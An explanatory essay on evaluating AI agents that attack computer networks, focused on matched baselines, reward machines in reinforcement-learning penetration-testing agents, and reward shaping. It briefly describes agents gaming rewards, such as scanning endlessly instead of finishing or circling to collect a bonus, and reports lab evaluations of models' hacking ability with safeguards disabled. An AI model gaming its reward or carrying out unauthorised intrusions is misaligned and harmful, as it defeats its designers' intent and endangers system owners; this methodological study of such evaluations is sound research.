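# Matched Baselines in Offensive-Security Evaluations of AI Agents: Comparing Learning Agents With and Without Structured Guidance

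## What is compared when an agent is tested with and without guidance?

Offensive-security evaluations of AI measure how well an agent can break into computer systems. An agent is a program that chooses a series of actions by itself to reach a goal. Evaluators often give the agent structured guidance, which is knowledge of how an attack is organised that the designers have made explicit. Many report that the guided agent does better than an unguided one. Whether the improvement can be attributed to the guidance depends on what else differed between the two agents.

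### Penetration tests, challenges and ranges

The tasks come from penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. NIST, the US standards institute, divides such a test into four phases in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008). During planning, the testers agree on rules and goals with management but do not test anything yet. During discovery, they find the machines, work out what software they run, and compare that software with lists of known weaknesses. In the attack phase, they try to use a weakness to gain access. That access is often partial, so they raise their privileges and return to discovery from their new position. Reporting runs alongside the other phases. Because testers loop between attack and discovery, a network attack becomes a long series of steps, each dependent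 on the one before. This is the main reason to expect that a map of the stages might help an agent. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* lists time, resources and skills among the limits that human testers also work within.

Evaluators use three main types of test environment. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the solver must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", which makes success easy to check. These challenges test particular skills in isolation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs sets of them on new models. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), each model had about five runs of up to 50 million tokens on the harder challenges. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

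A simulated network is a program that keeps a record of imaginary computers, their connections and their weak points, and calculates the result of each action. Simulation is fast and uses few resources, which matters for agents that need a lot of practice. In *SoK*, a comparison of autonomous penetration-testing agents, Simon and Mees (2024) describe several simulators, including the Network Attack Simulator, which began as a student's thesis project, and Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, which concentrates on what happens after an initial breach and includes a simple defender. Simon and Mees accept that these could be called toy problems, but value them as a common ground for testing algorithms.

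A cyber range is a network of real or virtual machines built so that people or programs can try attacks safely. According to NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a range may also imitate the surrounding internet, including web pages and email. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network, and the full attack takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, wrote that the institute moved towards ranges because capture-the-flag challenges have too little realism and complexity and hardly any defensive monitoring. Evaluators also combine different types of test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, combined small, well-scoped tasks with full attack workflows and a search for unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware.

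Laboratories measure this partly because their own safety rules depend on the results. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026 the company could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached that threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it then tightened its security controls and paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet them. Governments also use the results. AISI tracks the rate of progress to inform official preparations, though it calls evaluations an imperfect measure of real-world impact. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to let attackers work faster, more efficiently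 and at larger scale, without much changing their goals.

### Agents that learn from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (Schwartz, 2018), the thesis behind the Network Attack Simulator, describes how to model a network attack as a reinforcement learning problem.

For example, a network might have three machines in a row. Anyone can reach the web server, only the web server can reach an office computer, and only the office computer can reach a database, which is the goal. The agent has six possible actions, since it can scan or attack each machine. An attack works only on a machine that the agent can reach and has already scanned.

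The state is everything the agent has found out and taken over so far, such as "web server taken, office computer scanned, database unknown". The reward is the number that the environment returns after each action. Schwartz used the value of any machine taken minus a penalty for the action. In this example, the penalty is 1 point per action and the database is worth 100. A step is one action and the environment's response. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting state to success or a step limit. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means improving that rule.

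The discount factor sets how much a later reward is worth relative to an immediate one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that arrives *t* steps after the first is multiplied by 0.9 to the power *t*. The shortest successful episode on the toy network takes six steps and earns 94 points, or about 54 after discounting. An agent that needs twelve steps earns about 24 after discounting. Discounting therefore favours short routes far more strongly than the action costs alone would.

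How does the policy improve? In Q-learning, a standard method that Schwartz used, the agent stores a value *Q* for every pair of state and action, an estimate of the total discounted reward to come. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *γ* is the discount factor, *s′* is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions *a′* available there, and *α* sets the size of the correction. Suppose all values start at zero and *α* is 0.5. The first time the agent takes the database, the value of that last action rises to 49.5. The scan just before it gains nothing, because no action after it had a positive value yet when the agent made the scan. The scan's value rises to about 21.5 when the agent follows the same path again. Repeated passes spread value backwards from the goal in this way, one action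 at a time.

An agent choosing at random needs 36 steps on average to reach the database the first time, since only one of the six actions in each state makes progress. That is manageable with three machines, but the number of states grows very quickly as machines and services are added. Schwartz's simulator records each service on each machine as present, absent or unknown, which gives 3^(services × machines) combinations. Three machines with two services each make 729 combinations, and ten machines with five services each make about 7 × 10²³. No table can hold that many values, so for larger computer networks researchers replace the table with a neural network, whose weights (its adjustable internal numbers) encode the estimates. For this kind of agent, learning means changing the weights during training, or the table's values in a small problem.

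### Agents built on language models

A language model alone only produces text. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) traces the change from early systems, which suggested next steps to a human operator, to later ones that carry out the attack stages themselves. A model becomes an agent when it runs inside a harness, the software that provides tools, memory, prompts and a control loop. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks whose definition fits security work equally well, splits the harness into three procedures. One selects the model's input at each turn, another carries out its actions and updates the record, and the last decides when to stop. On this definition, an agent is a model paired with a harness, so the same model in a different harness is a different agent.

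*Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) presents a deliberately small, 630-line harness for penetration-testing research. A planner maintains the long-term plan and assigns one task at a time. For each task, the harness starts a new executor, which issues the commands and returns a summary. The harness then discards the executor and its working memory. Later tasks can still draw on the summary, the planner's current plan and a shared store of findings that both the planner and executor can add to.

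This is a kind of learning, but it doesn't change the model's weights. The agent only accumulates text in its context, the material the model has in front of it, and the next attempt starts from nothing unless the harness carries notes over. However, *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers and found a growing group of systems whose developers train the language model itself with reinforcement learning on security challenges. The word "learning" in a paper's title can therefore refer to either kind.

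Whether an agent learns between attempts matters for any comparison. A reinforcement-learning agent can learn from each of 200 episodes, and guidance can affect its final weights. A language-model agent with fixed weights and no saved notes carries nothing over between 200 attempts, so guidance changes only the text or options available within each one.

### Forms of guidance

A reward machine is a small state machine that tracks which stage of the task the agent is in and gives rewards accordingly, so the agent can earn rewards before it completes the task. *A Unified Modeling Framework for Automated Penetration Testing* (2025) cites a 2024 paper that applied reward machines to penetration testing. An attack tree puts the goal at the top and branches downwards into the ways of reaching it. A planner chooses the next task, either by calculation from a formal description of what each action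 requires and achieves, or through a separate call to a language model, as in Cochise. A hint is information about the particular target or the next move. A checklist lists the stages to go through, in the same order for every target.

These differ a good deal in how much information they give the agent. A checklist fits any network, whereas a hint may contain part of the answer. Attack graphs, which are related to attack trees, map every known route through one specific network. They require complete knowledge of that network, which, as Schwartz pointed out, a real attacker would not have. The task tree in Cochise is near the other extreme, since the designers supply an empty format and the planner fills it in during the attack.

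An "unguided" agent is also not always free of structure. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) tested a formal planner on 20 tasks, with three runs each. One of its comparison agents used a structured planning file in place of its harness's usual to-do list, so it would have had a list to plan with even without the file.

### Matched baselines and confounds

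A matched baseline is a comparison agent that differs from the tested one only in the factor under study. Any other difference that could have produced the result is a confound.

Suppose an evaluator gives a guided agent 200 attempts at each of many test networks and an unguided agent 50, and counts a network as broken if any attempt succeeds. Suppose also that the guidance has no effect, so each attempt has a 1% chance of success with or without it, independent of the rest. The guided agent will break about 87% of the networks and the unguided one about 40%. These figures will be accurate, but the guided agent's success rate will be more than twice as high only because it had more attempts.

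Giving the guided agent more attempts can make even harmful guidance look helpful. If guidance halves the chance of success per attempt from 1% to 0.5%, a guided agent with 200 attempts per network still breaks about 63% of the networks, while a baseline agent with 50 attempts breaks about 40%. With 50 attempts each, the guided agent would break only about 22%, and the harm would be clear. The distortion may be larger for agents that learn between attempts, since the extra 150 attempts also serve as training.

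Differences in system design are harder to spot as confounds than the number of attempts. Happe and Cito complain that published penetration-testing systems often combine choices of architecture, prompts and tools, so nobody can tell what each choice adds to a simple agent. Simon and Mees found a similar problem with reinforcement-learning agents, where differences in the simulated environment, scenario and algorithm make it hard to draw conclusions across papers.

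*MedicalHarness* is a useful example of matching for language-model agents. The researchers swapped harnesses but kept the same tasks and environments, model version, serving software, context window size, time limit and random seeds. Each harness otherwise ran as released, with its own prompts and its own rules for retrying and stopping. This allows a fair comparison of whole harnesses, but it cannot show how much a planner inside one of them contributed, because the prompts and retry rules also changed. To measure the planner's effect, an evaluator has to run the same harness with the planner on and off.

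### Three questions, seldom one experiment

Evaluators can test whether guidance helps by comparing the scores of two matched agents, one with guidance and one without. The difference can be informative even if both scores are low. An evaluator short of money can therefore cap both agents at a small budget and still learn something about the guidance at that budget.

When the question is how able an agent is, the level of its score matters, and a small token cap makes that level misleading. On The Last Ones, AISI found that models kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens, and it expected more progress beyond that. A matched experiment at a fraction of that budget could measure the effect of guidance correctly but badly understate what either agent can do. An experiment can also show what an agent can do without measuring the effect of guidance. With Cochise, Happe and Cito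 ran two models five times each on a Windows test network, and each model took over all of the network's three domains in three of its five runs. This is good evidence that the model and harness together can take over the network, but it does not isolate the planner's contribution, and Happe and Cito explicitly do not claim that it proves their architecture is the best.

How dangerous an agent is depends in large part on the defences it would meet, the cost of running it and who can get hold of it. The Last Ones range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether a model that beat it could attack a well-defended system. Ranges have since become harder, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports success against stronger security controls, with the models' safeguards disabled. Danger can also grow even if the most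 capable models do not improve. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reported the National Cyber Security Centre's finding that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers were exploiting old weaknesses with cheap models and ready-made frameworks originally meant for authorised testing. The agency saw more speed, scale and persistence at lower cost, but no new capability in the tools.

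## How does a reward machine guide an agent, and what did the experiment find?

Li, Dai and Yan (2024), in *Knowledge-Informed Auto-Penetration Testing Based on Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machine*, tested whether guidance helps an agent that learns from reward. They trained four agents on the same simulated networks. All four received their rewards from a reward machine, but only two also used it to track which stage of the attack they had reached. The study is early and small, with two networks, 100 training episodes per agent and no mention of repeated training runs. It is worth describing in detail because Li and colleagues argued explicitly that their agents were comparable.

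### Events, stages and rewards

A program calculates an agent's reward, but the agent normally receives only the resulting numbers. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, proposed also showing the agent the program's structure. In their running example, an agent on a grid must deliver coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. At the first stage, the agent has no coffee, and reaching the office earns nothing. Picking up coffee moves the reward machine to the second stage, where reaching the office earns 1 point and ends the task. Breaking a decoration at either stage ends the task with no reward.

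Arriving at the office can therefore earn 1 point or nothing, depending on what happened earlier. To tell the two situations apart, an agent needs to know the stage as well as its position on the grid.

After every step, an event detector compares the agent's observations before and after the action and lists the events that occurred. The reward machine then applies two rules. If *u* is the current stage and *E* is the set of events, the rules are:

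next stage = δᵤ(u, E)

reward = δᵣ(u, E)

In the general form, the second rule returns a reward function, so the reward can also depend on details of the action. Both machines in the penetration-testing experiment use fixed rewards.

Li and colleagues studied lateral movement, the part of an attack in which an intruder who already controls one computer spreads to others. They based their events on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Most events are the successful outcome of a tactic, such as "privilege elevated" or "discovered new credentials" (login details such as passwords). A few describe the agent's situation instead, such as having credentials it has not yet tried.

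The simpler of their two machines has four stages, counting the end of the task as one:

| Current stage | What happens | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find credentials | The agent finds new credentials | Connect | 0 |
| Connect | The agent connects to a new computer | Raise privileges | 0 |
| Connect | The agent runs out of credentials without connecting | Find credentials | 0 |
| Raise privileges | The agent raises its privileges and reaches the overall goal | Finished | 10 |
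| Raise privileges | The agent raises its privileges, has not reached the goal, and has unused credentials | Connect | 1 |
| Raise privileges | The agent raises its privileges, has not reached the goal, and has no unused credentials | Find credentials | 1 |

Suppose the agent's first action reveals two passwords. It uses one to connect to a second computer and raises its privileges there, which earns 1 point. Since the other password is still unused, the machine returns to the connection stage. That password opens nothing, so the machine goes back to the search for credentials. The agent finds another password, connects to the computer it was looking for, and raises its privileges for 10 points. The attack takes seven steps. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Li and colleagues used, the two rewards are worth 0.81 and about 5.3 points when discounted to the start of the attack.

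The small rewards matter more on longer routes. The best agents in this experiment needed about 23 steps to reach the goal, and at that distance its 10 points are worth only about 1 point at the start. An agent can earn the point for its first captured computer in as few as three steps, in which case that point is worth 0.81 at the start. An untrained agent can therefore learn something useful well before it first reaches the goal.

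The five-stage machine adds a search for new computers before the search for credentials. The agent often finds credentials together with the computer they open, in which case the machine skips straight to the connection stage. If the agent later runs out of credentials without reaching the goal, the machine can send it back to look for new computers. The extra stage is meant to divide the task more finely and brings no reward of its own. The agent still earns 1 point for raising its privileges and 10 for reaching the goal.

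### From one neural network to one per stage

The two agents without stage tracking used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of values. The network takes the agent's observation and estimates the value of every possible action. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks one at random to explore. Li and colleagues set the exploration parameter to 0.3, so the agent chose randomly on about 30% of steps.

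The agent stores every experience (the observation, the action, the reward and the next observation) in a memory called a replay buffer. After each step it draws 100 stored experiences at random and uses them to adjust the neural network's weights by the same rule as ordinary Q-learning. A second copy of the network, called the target network, supplies the value of the best next action. The agent updates this copy only once every 10 steps, so the values it learns towards do not shift with every adjustment.

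The guided agents used a variant with a separate neural network for each stage. The current stage determines which one chooses the action. Learning connects them, because an action can move the attack from one stage to another. If an action at stage *u* leads to stage *u′*, the agent adjusts its estimate towards:

r + γ · max Q<sub>u′</sub>(o′, a′)

Here *o′* is the new observation, and the other symbols mean what they do in ordinary Q-learning. The value of the next action comes from the target copy for the new stage.

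The last computer on a route is a simple example. At the privilege stage, the right action earns 10 points and ends the task, so its value is 10. At the connection stage, the right action earns nothing but leads to the privilege stage, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Finding the necessary credential is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The reward for the goal reaches the earlier stages even though each has its own neural network. The finished stage doesn't need a network because nothing more can happen there, so the agent trains three networks with the four-stage machine and four with the five-stage one.

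In the original method of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the agent can learn from a single step what would have happened at every stage of the task, not just the current one. Suppose the coffee agent wanders into the office before it has any coffee. An ordinary learner finds out only that the office is a bad place to look for coffee. With the reward machine's rules, the agent can also work out that the same move would have earned 1 point at the second stage, and update its estimates for that stage. By the time it finds coffee, it may already know the way to the office.

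It is unclear whether the penetration-testing agents had this advantage. Li and colleagues write that their method can train the sub-policies for all stages simultaneously, but the algorithm they print stores each experience only with the stage the agent was actually in. If their program followed that algorithm, a random batch would still mix experiences from several stages and so train several neural networks at once, but it would not contain the additional "what if" lessons.

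### Four agents on two simulated networks

The experiment ran in CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator for attacks in which the first computer has already been breached. According to Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021), the simulator runs no real attack code. Each weakness is an abstract rule with a condition for when it applies, a probability of success and an outcome, such as a leaked credential or control of a computer. The attacker starts with one computer and has to discover the others. It can run a local attack on a computer it controls, attack another one remotely, or use a credential to connect to a computer.

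Microsoft also describes a small example network that an attacker can take over in about 20 actions, though a person playing it for the first time needs about 50. The list of possible actions is much longer, because each connection combines a starting computer, a target, a port (a numbered entry point) and a credential. In the formulation that Li and colleagues used, an agent that allows for ten computers, five ports and five credentials has 10 × 9 × 5 × 5 = 2,250 possible connections, not counting other kinds of attack. Knowing when to connect and when to look for credentials could save such an agent many failed attempts.

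In this experiment, the agent scans automatically after each action rather than choosing when to scan, so one step consists of an action and the scan that follows it.

The researchers used two of the simulator's ready-made networks. The chain network is a row of computers, with eight links between Linux and Windows computers and the target at the far end. The agent has to raise its privileges on every computer along the way. The mesh network has more branches and contains four targets. The agent can take over two of them, and its goal is to capture both.

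Four agents took part:

- a guided agent with the four-stage machine
- a reward-only agent with the four-stage machine
- a guided agent with the five-stage machine
- a reward-only agent with the five-stage machine

The guided agents used the reward machines both to get rewards and to select the neural network for the current stage. The reward-only agents got rewards from the same machines but had no direct information about the stage.

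Each agent trained for 100 episodes, and its trained policy was then evaluated over 50 more. An episode ended when the agent had captured all the attainable targets or taken 1,500 actions. All four agents used the same learning rate, discount factor, batch size and exploration setting, and each of their neural networks had two hidden layers of 150 units.

Li and colleagues argue that agents in the same environment are comparable because the same interaction always earns the same reward. This rules out the possibility that the guided agents did better or worse because they received larger rewards for the same interactions. Equal rewards may not be enough to make the comparison fair, however.

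The reward-only agents still relied on expert knowledge, because an expert had decided which achievements would earn points. Li and colleagues go too far when they call them "agents without knowledge embedding" in their abstract. An agent trained on CyberBattleSim's own reward, which is based on the value of each captured computer, would have been a better example. Without one, the experiment shows what the agents gained from stage tracking on top of the machine's reward, but not what they gained from the reward machine as a whole.

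### Results on the chain network

The table gives the mean number of steps per episode, so lower figures are better.

| Agent | Reward machine | Training | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided | Four-stage | 186.13 | 23.48 |
| Reward-only | Four-stage | 374.71 | 29.76 |
| Guided | Five-stage | 104.48 | 21.32 |
| Reward-only | Five-stage | 218.39 | 767.46 |

During training, the guided agents needed about half as many steps as the reward-only agents with either machine. After 200 steps, they had also collected more reward, averaging about 15 points with the four-stage machine and 16 with the five-stage one, compared with about 10 and 13 for the reward-only agents. These results fit the study's main claim that reward machines help agents learn attack policies faster.

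The evidence for a better final policy is weaker. With the four-stage machine, the guided agent needed roughly six fewer steps in evaluation than the reward-only agent, a reduction of about 21%, and both had clearly learned to reach the target. With the five-stage machine, the difference was much larger, but it came from one reward-only agent whose results varied widely between episodes. That agent had done better in training than the other reward-only agent, and without repeated training runs, we can't tell whether its poor evaluation was typical or due to chance.

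Li and colleagues also conclude that more detailed knowledge works better. The guided agent with four stages needed 78% more steps in training than the one with five. However, the reward-only agents differed by almost as much, although neither had information about the stage, so the finer division of the task cannot explain all of the improvement. In evaluation, the two guided agents differed by only about two steps.

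On the mesh network, the guided agents again had lower median step counts than the reward-only agents, both in training and in evaluation.

Each evaluation used the network on which the agent had trained. Microsoft points out that an agent can succeed in a fixed network by memorising a sequence of actions that would be useless elsewhere. The results therefore show how quickly and how well the agents learned two particular networks, but not whether stage tracking produces skills that would work on a new one.

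### What the guided agents had besides guidance

The most obvious difference is that the guided agents knew the stage of the attack. A reward-only agent could work out part of this from its observations, which showed the computers it controlled, the credentials it had not yet used, and whether its latest action had moved it to a new computer. But the last of these covers only one step, whereas a reward machine can stay at the privilege stage for longer, which gives the agent a form of memory. Rewards for similar actions can also differ by stage, which may look random to an agent that doesn't know the stage.

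One could reasonably say that knowing the stage is the guidance, and that the experiment was meant to find an advantage from it. It is harder to say this about the guided agent's use of a separate neural network for each stage. When a guided agent learns something about raising privileges, it changes only the weights for that stage, without affecting what it knows about finding credentials. A reward-only agent stores everything in one set of weights, so a change that helps with one part of the attack may harm another.

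The guided agent also has more trainable weights, because it uses several neural networks, each with the same layers as the reward-only agent's single network. It has three times as many weights with the four-stage machine and four times as many with the five-stage machine. This isn't automatically an advantage, because if the agent draws the same 100 experiences per step and divides them between its networks, each network learns from fewer examples. The experiment did not include a reward-only agent with a larger network to check whether the difference in capacity mattered.

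Training the sub-policies simultaneously may also have helped the guided agents, though how much depends on how the program used each experience. If each experience trained only the neural network for the stage in which it occurred, the guided agents received no more training examples than the others. If the program also generated the "what if" experiences of the original method, the guided agents could learn several times from the same step. Some of the difference in training speed would then come from reusing data, which is possible only if the designer knows the machine's rules.

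Toro Icarte and colleagues used a baseline that would have helped to separate these effects. It is an ordinary learner that receives the current stage along with its observation but does not learn from imagined experiences at other stages. They call it the cross-product baseline because it treats each combination of environment state and stage as a separate state. Agents that learned from the imagined experiences outperformed it in all their experiments, so knowing the stage did not account for the whole benefit of a reward machine in those tasks. The experiments used grid worlds, moving balls and a simulated running robot, so the result may not carry over to computer networks.

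They also compared separate neural networks for each stage with a single one that covered all stages, in a task where the agent had to touch coloured balls in a given order. Both versions learned from the additional experiences and performed about equally well, but the single network had to be much larger, with three layers of 1,024 units, while each separate network had six layers of 64. This suggests that splitting the policy by stage can make up for small networks. The reward-only agents in the penetration-testing experiment had just 150 units per layer, which alone might have put them at a disadvantage.

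Because of these differences, the halved training time can be attributed only to the combination of stage tracking, separate neural networks, extra capacity and possibly better use of experience. Knowing the stage probably contributed, but the experiment cannot show how much.

### What has followed

Other researchers have since extended stage machines in several directions, including defence. *Preliminary Investigation into Uncertainty-Aware Attack Stage Classification* (2025) describes a defender who sees a series of suspicious actions and tries to infer which stage the attacker has reached, much as one might infer the hidden stage of a reward machine from an agent's behaviour.

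The research group behind the 2024 experiment later worked with language models. In *RefPentester*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) used a seven-stage machine, from gathering information to writing documentation, to help GPT-4o advise a human operator. They tested their system and GPT-4o alone three times each on one practice computer. Their system led the operator to all six flags, and GPT-4o alone led the operator to five. The system also looked up security knowledge in a database and kept logs of earlier successes and failures. Dai and colleagues left the question of which component helped most to future work, so this result is even weaker evidence about the stage machine itself than the earlier experiment.

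*The MAL Simulator* (2026) reports on a trained agent that attacked 15 scenarios it had not seen in training, with 10 episodes in each. In every episode, it earned higher returns than two systematic search methods and a random one. Its average return was close to its average on the training scenarios. The experiment did not test guidance, but the same kind of evaluation could show whether a guided agent had learned more than one fixed route.

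The closest successor to the 2024 experiment is *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026). It cites that experiment and replaces the reward machine with a reward behaviour tree, which divides a task into branches and can track progress on several computers at once. The attackers face an active defender in a simulated company network with three sections. The tree rewards an attacker first for disrupting several computers as a distraction, then for moving through the network to an important server, and finally for disrupting that server repeatedly.

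This study includes the comparison with an ordinary reward that was missing in 2024. One attacker learned from the simulator's own reward, a second learned from the tree's rewards, and a third received the tree's rewards and the tree's current stage. The third attacker had a single policy that took the stage into account, so its comparison with the second is less confounded by the use of separate neural networks. Potteiger and colleagues measured success as the share of an episode's steps on which the attacker disrupted the important server.

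In the scenario with the most attack options, agents trained on the simulator's own reward had a success rate of 0.24 against one trained defender and 0.15 against another. With the tree's rewards alone, the rates were 0.73 and 0.60. Adding knowledge of the stage changed them to 0.67 and 0.63. Nearly all of the improvement in final success therefore came from the tree's rewards. Knowledge of the stage mainly made learning faster on average, consistent with the training results from 2024.

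Potteiger and colleagues trained every attacker four times and kept the most successful policy, so these figures show each method at its best. Each training run lasted 1.25 million steps, far longer than in the earlier study. The measure counts disruptions of the server, so a reward tied more directly to the server naturally helps. Even so, the results make it plausible that the reward-only agents of 2024 already had much of what a reward machine can offer. Guidance also had limits, as no attacker restricted to the original set of actions succeeded against the second defender, with or without the tree.

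## Why must both agents earn the same reward, and is that enough?

A learning agent's reward defines its task, so two agents with different rewards are learning different tasks. Li and colleagues avoided this by using the same reward rules for every agent in a given environment. That makes a comparison possible, but one agent can still have more information than the other, train more on the same experience, or have a larger neural network.

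### Different rewards make different problems

Evaluators often report an agent's total reward, which depends on the scale the designers chose. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026), an attacker earns 100 points for success and loses 1 point per step and 10 per failed action. *Mind the Gap* (2024) gives 1,000 points for taking over the target and 100 for useful information about it, and deducts 10 for a wrong action.

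Suppose an attacker gathers two pieces of information, makes five mistakes and takes over the target in 20 steps. If the usual one-point deduction for each step also applies to failed actions, the attacker scores 30 on the first scale and 1,150 on the second. An attacker that does the same except for the final takeover scores −70 and 150. The failed attack on the second scale therefore scores higher than the successful attack on the first.

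Converting the totals to a common scale afterwards would not solve the problem, because the reward also affects what the agent learns to do. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 earns 10 points for reaching its goal, and 1 point for every step on which it scans a machine it has already scanned. Scanning forever is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

Endless scanning is worth 10 points, as much as reaching the goal at once. If the goal is two steps away, it is worth only 9 points, so the agent does better by never finishing. A step limit barely helps, because the first 50 scans bring in 9.95 of the 10 points. On long routes, even a tiny bonus can outweigh the goal. The best agents in the 2024 experiment needed about 23 steps, and at that distance a 10-point goal is worth slightly less than an endless bonus of 0.1 per step.

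In *Numeric Reward Machines*, Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2024) studied a similar case, in which an agent on a grid earns *r* for each step towards either of two targets and *R* for reaching one. The agent could collect *r* forever by walking back and forth between the targets. They showed that it will take a shortest route if *r* is less than *R*(1 − γ). With *R* = 10 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 1 point per step. At exactly 1 point, every route is worth 10 points, including walking back and forth forever.

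*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, cites a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not punish it for cycling away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point.

If the guided agent alone had such a bonus, it could earn more than the baseline without completing an attack. An evaluator who counted completed attacks instead of reward would conclude that the guidance was harmful, when the bonus was the cause.

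### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often add small rewards along the way because an agent that earns nothing until the end has little to learn from. This is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of it that does not change which policy is best. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which usually estimates how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, it receives its normal reward plus

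F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the start of an attack has a potential of 0 and control of the web server has a potential of 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking the server earns an extra 0.9 × 4 − 0 = 3.6 points. If the agent then does nothing useful, each further step earns 0.9 × 4 − 4 = −0.4. After discounting, an endless series of these losses, starting one step later, totals −3.6 points, so the agent gains nothing by taking the server and stopping there.

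The general proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode of *T* steps, each discounted to the start:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel in a telescoping sum. The last term is zero if the final state has a potential of zero, and in an endless episode discounting shrinks it to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total reward therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

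Shaping also leaves the ranking of actions within each state unchanged. Klassen's slides show that it lowers the value of every action in state *s* by the same amount, Φ(*s*).

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that every state in which a finite-length episode can end must have zero potential. Otherwise, part of the extra reward remains. An agent that hits a 20-step limit in a state with a potential of 8 keeps about 1 point for having been near the goal, even though it failed.

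The potential can also depend on the stage of a reward machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues calculated it automatically by treating the machine as a small decision problem. In their coffee task with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent receives an extra 0.09 points for each step it spends without coffee and 0.1 for each step with it. It also receives 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has coffee, which ends the task in failure. This brings no advantage over waiting forever, because 0.09 per step also adds up to 0.9 after discounting.

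Other kinds of reward lack this guarantee. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they may favor a policy that is worse at the original task unless the designer knows more about the environment. The machines of Li and colleagues give 1 point for raising privileges on a computer along the way and never take it back. Suppose an agent is 15 steps from its 10-point goal and could raise privileges on an extra computer with a three-step detour. Ignoring any other such points, the direct route is worth about 2.3 points and the detour about 2.5. An agent that learned its task perfectly would take the detour and look worse when measured by steps to the goal. Both agents in each pair had this same incentive, which is a good reason to keep the rewards equal even when they are imperfect.

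Potential-based shaping can still change how fast an agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on a learner's updates as starting its value estimates at the potentials. The designer's knowledge therefore gives the agent a head start, or a handicap if the potentials are misleading. If only the guided agent receives shaping, an evaluator can still compare the two final policies by their original reward, but a difference in learning speed will include the effect of what the designer knew when choosing the potentials.

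### Experiments with rewards for cyber agents

The most thorough experiments involve agents that defend networks. In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) trained 15 defenders for each setting on altered rewards in a simulated company network, but scored them all on the original reward. That reward consists of penalties, from 0.1 points for losing control of a minor computer to 10 for the disruption of an important server.

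In one setting, every penalty was divided by ten. Mathematically, this leaves the best policy unchanged. Against an attacker that already knew the network's layout, the agents learned more slowly but ended with about the same score as the baseline, roughly −16. Against an attacker that had to explore the network, they scored −43.7 on average, compared with −17.0 for the baseline. Multiplying the penalties by ten instead gave −17.2. Deep learning methods can be sensitive to the size of the rewards, so matched agents should have the same reward on the same scale.

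Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *Less is more?*, compared a dense reward, which deducted a point for every compromised machine, with sparse rewards that depended only on whether all or none of the machines were compromised. When the attacker moved first in each step and the defender could only scan or restore machines, agents rewarded for a completely clean network achieved the best possible score, −0.90, at every size from 2 to 50 machines. With the dense reward, the score fell to −7.68 at 50 machines. When the defender moved first, the dense reward did better, scoring −8.30 against −12.68 for the sparse one. The defender could then earn the sparse reward only when the attacker did nothing, which happened 10% of the time.

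*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026), the newest and largest of these studies, tested five rewards with 25 training runs per setting. It scored the agents by the number of machines compromised at the worst moment of each step, whether or not the training reward had counted those machines. The table shows average scores across networks of 2 to 50 machines for defenders that could also place decoys, and lower scores are better.

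| Training reward | Compromised machines |
|---|---|
| +1 if none is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 |
| +1 if none is compromised | 2.69 |
| −1 per compromised machine, plus penalties for costly actions | 6.21 |
| −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 |
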